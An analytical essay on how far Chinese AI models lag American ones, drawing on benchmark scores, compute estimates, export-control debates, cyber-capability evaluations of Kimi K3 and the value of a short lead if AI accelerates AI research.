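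News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which can make a lag of several months sound trivial. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) cites Stanford's figure of 2.7% for March, ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. At the end of 2025, the best American model scored 154.0 on Epoch AI's index and the best Chinese model scored 145.3, a difference of less than 6%. Epoch AI found that the top American score rises by about 14 points a year, so the difference amounted to about seven and a half months of American progress.

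The lag also varies by skill. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted his estimate with the arrival of Kimi K3 ten weeks later. But UK AISI and CAISI's later tests of the model's hacking skills, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), support his estimate. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between step 28 and step 29. On 41 tasks exploiting flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average.

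### Why the model gap is smaller than the compute gap

The rest of the world has about ten times as much compute as China, or six times as much as Chinese companies have if the chips they rent are included. If frontier compute triples every year, as in the earlier examples, a country with a tenth of the compute should be about 25 months behind. At McGuire's faster rate for the largest training runs, 4.2 times a year, it would be 19 months behind. The measured lag is between a quarter and a half of that.

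Better methods could close much of the gap. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, cites DeepSeek, which built competitive models cheaply by managing memory well and using synthetic data. Suppose the compute used for frontier models triples each year, better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and Chinese developers learn of those methods at once. The frontier then advances as if compute grew ninefold a year, and a tenfold shortage of chips puts Chinese developers only about 13 months behind.

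Efficiency can partly make up for having less compute, as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking showed in late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with about a sixteenth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Kimi came out three months after GPT-5 and scored five points lower, equivalent to about four months of progress, so it was around seven months behind in total.

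Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, objects that finding better methods itself takes compute, because researchers must run experiments. This is a good reason to expect the country with more chips to make more of the discoveries, but the other country can still use them once they are known.

Copying could account for much of the rest. Training on an American model's answers helps a developer most with tasks that model does freely, such as programming, and least with tasks it refuses, such as writing attacks on software. Kimi K3's scores fit this pattern. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* takes the model's weak hacking results as support for White House adviser Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot copied Anthropic's models. However, Moonshot may instead have put little effort into hacking ability. *On Kimi K3*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says copying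 is clearly only part of the explanation and notes that the model's score on Epoch AI's index exactly matches the existing Chinese trend.

The controls may also work slowly. Chips last for years, so models released in 2026 could still rely on hardware that Chinese firms bought before the rules tightened. Huawei's HBM stockpile is only now running out, and the rule against renting chips abroad took effect in November. If so, the lag should grow in 2027. It has not grown so far, averaging seven months from 2023 to 2025 and standing at about five when Kimi K3 appeared. If it does grow, analysts will struggle to say why, because the end of the stockpile, the rental rule and American efforts against copying all came at about the same time.

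A model's test score does not show how many copies of it a developer can run or how quickly they answer, both of which depend on chips. scaling01 says that Kimi K3 uses more computation to reach an answer than American models do. He also suspects that American companies are holding back their strongest models because the legal position on releasing them is uncertain. McGuire found that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on data centres as their Chinese competitors. America's lead in usable AI is therefore larger than its lead in test scores, at least for work that needs many copies of the best model.

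These explanations could all be true, and there isn't enough evidence to tell how much each one shortens the lag. The spread of methods probably shortens it the most, since it can reduce the expected lag to about a year without any copying. It is also the hardest for a government to prevent, because competitors often need little more than the knowledge that something works.

### Whether the controls are working

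Supporters of the controls start from the compute gap. Even with assumptions that favoured Huawei, including 2025 output at double the highest public estimate, McGuire found that its compute would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington, estimated that without chip exports or smuggling to China, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. Unlimited sales of the H200 could cut this ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

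Anthropic goes further, saying that if the United States stops smuggling, offshore rental and copying, it may be possible to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. More chips alone would not produce that lead. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* equates the present tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of about seven months. If each further tenfold increase added another seven months, a 12-month lead would require about 50 times China's compute and a 24-month lead nearly 2,700 times. On the same assumption, IFP's range would give a lead of 9 to 12 months. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter rules would leave the United States with about 11 times China's compute, hardly more than now. Its forecast therefore depends on stopping the copying and on AI speeding up American research. Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind.

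Chatham House replies that smugglers will meet the demand, that efficiency matters more and more, and that a country benefits from using AI widely, not only from building the best model. The paper accepts that the controls have left Chinese companies with less compute. Its proposals are closer to Anthropic's than its title suggests, since it also wants governments to restrict access to cloud computing and models.

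Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had given Chinese chipmakers the energy and government support to develop faster. By this argument, selling American chips to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on them. IFP instead predicted that Beijing would support its own chipmakers whatever Washington did, because it could require Chinese companies to buy their chips. Anthropic adds that China's main chip subsidies began years before the controls.

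In 2026, Washington allowed H200 sales, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. This weakens Huang's argument, since China pursued self-sufficiency even when it could buy H200s. It also counts against IFP and McGuire, who expected Chinese companies to import H200s in large numbers. McGuire had modelled imports of three million in 2026 and interpreted China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 as a bargaining tactic.

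The controls may still have strengthened Beijing's resolve to make its own chips, because a government that has been cut off once has reason to distrust any later offer of supply. But China remains short of memory and lithography machines. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the bans on advanced chips were.

The evidence that the controls have kept China short of compute is much stronger than the evidence that they have kept its models far behind.

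### What a lead of some months is worth

Even a short lead can be useful for security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at hacking. Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws that month than in all of 2025. By scaling01's estimate, Chinese models will match Mythos Preview's general ability about 11 months after its release, or nearly nine months if the fastest-improving Chinese companies keep up their pace. Defenders have that long to fix the flaws such a model can find, and perhaps longer, given Kimi K3's hacking results.

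A lead is worth more if AI speeds up AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment in November 2026 based partly on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also calculated from OpenAI's data that the prediction error of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Both findings suggest that progress has sped up, but each concerns only one company, and Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

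Suppose Chinese models begin seven months behind American ones, a gap of about eight points on Epoch AI's index if both improve by 14 points a year. If American progress doubles to 28 points a year and Chinese progress does not change, the gap after a year is 22 points. By the usual measure, the lag has grown only to nine and a half months, because American models gained those 22 points so quickly. But at their own pace, Chinese developers would need 19 months to reach the level American models had by then. If Chinese progress also doubled, after a delay of seven months, the lag would stay at seven months, but each month would represent twice as much progress.

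Chinese research could well speed up. Kimi K3 is among the best models at writing the low-level code that makes AI experiments run faster, and Chinese developers can use American models as research assistants too. But they would run fewer AI researchers, since a country with a tenth of the compute can run about a tenth as many of the same kind.

Others think that followers will catch up whatever the leader does, because they can skip the leader's failed experiments and copy its results. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese developers strong enough to change the economics of AI, so sabotaging or blacklisting one would still leave many others. Catching up late may be good enough for most commercial purposes. One investor told Axios that freely available models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries.

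That reasoning fails if the leader can use its head start to do something irreversible. That depends on how long automated research takes to produce a decisive capability. If it takes two years, a rival seven months behind has well over a year to copy, negotiate or attack, but if it takes three months, the leader finishes before the rival has started its own automated research.
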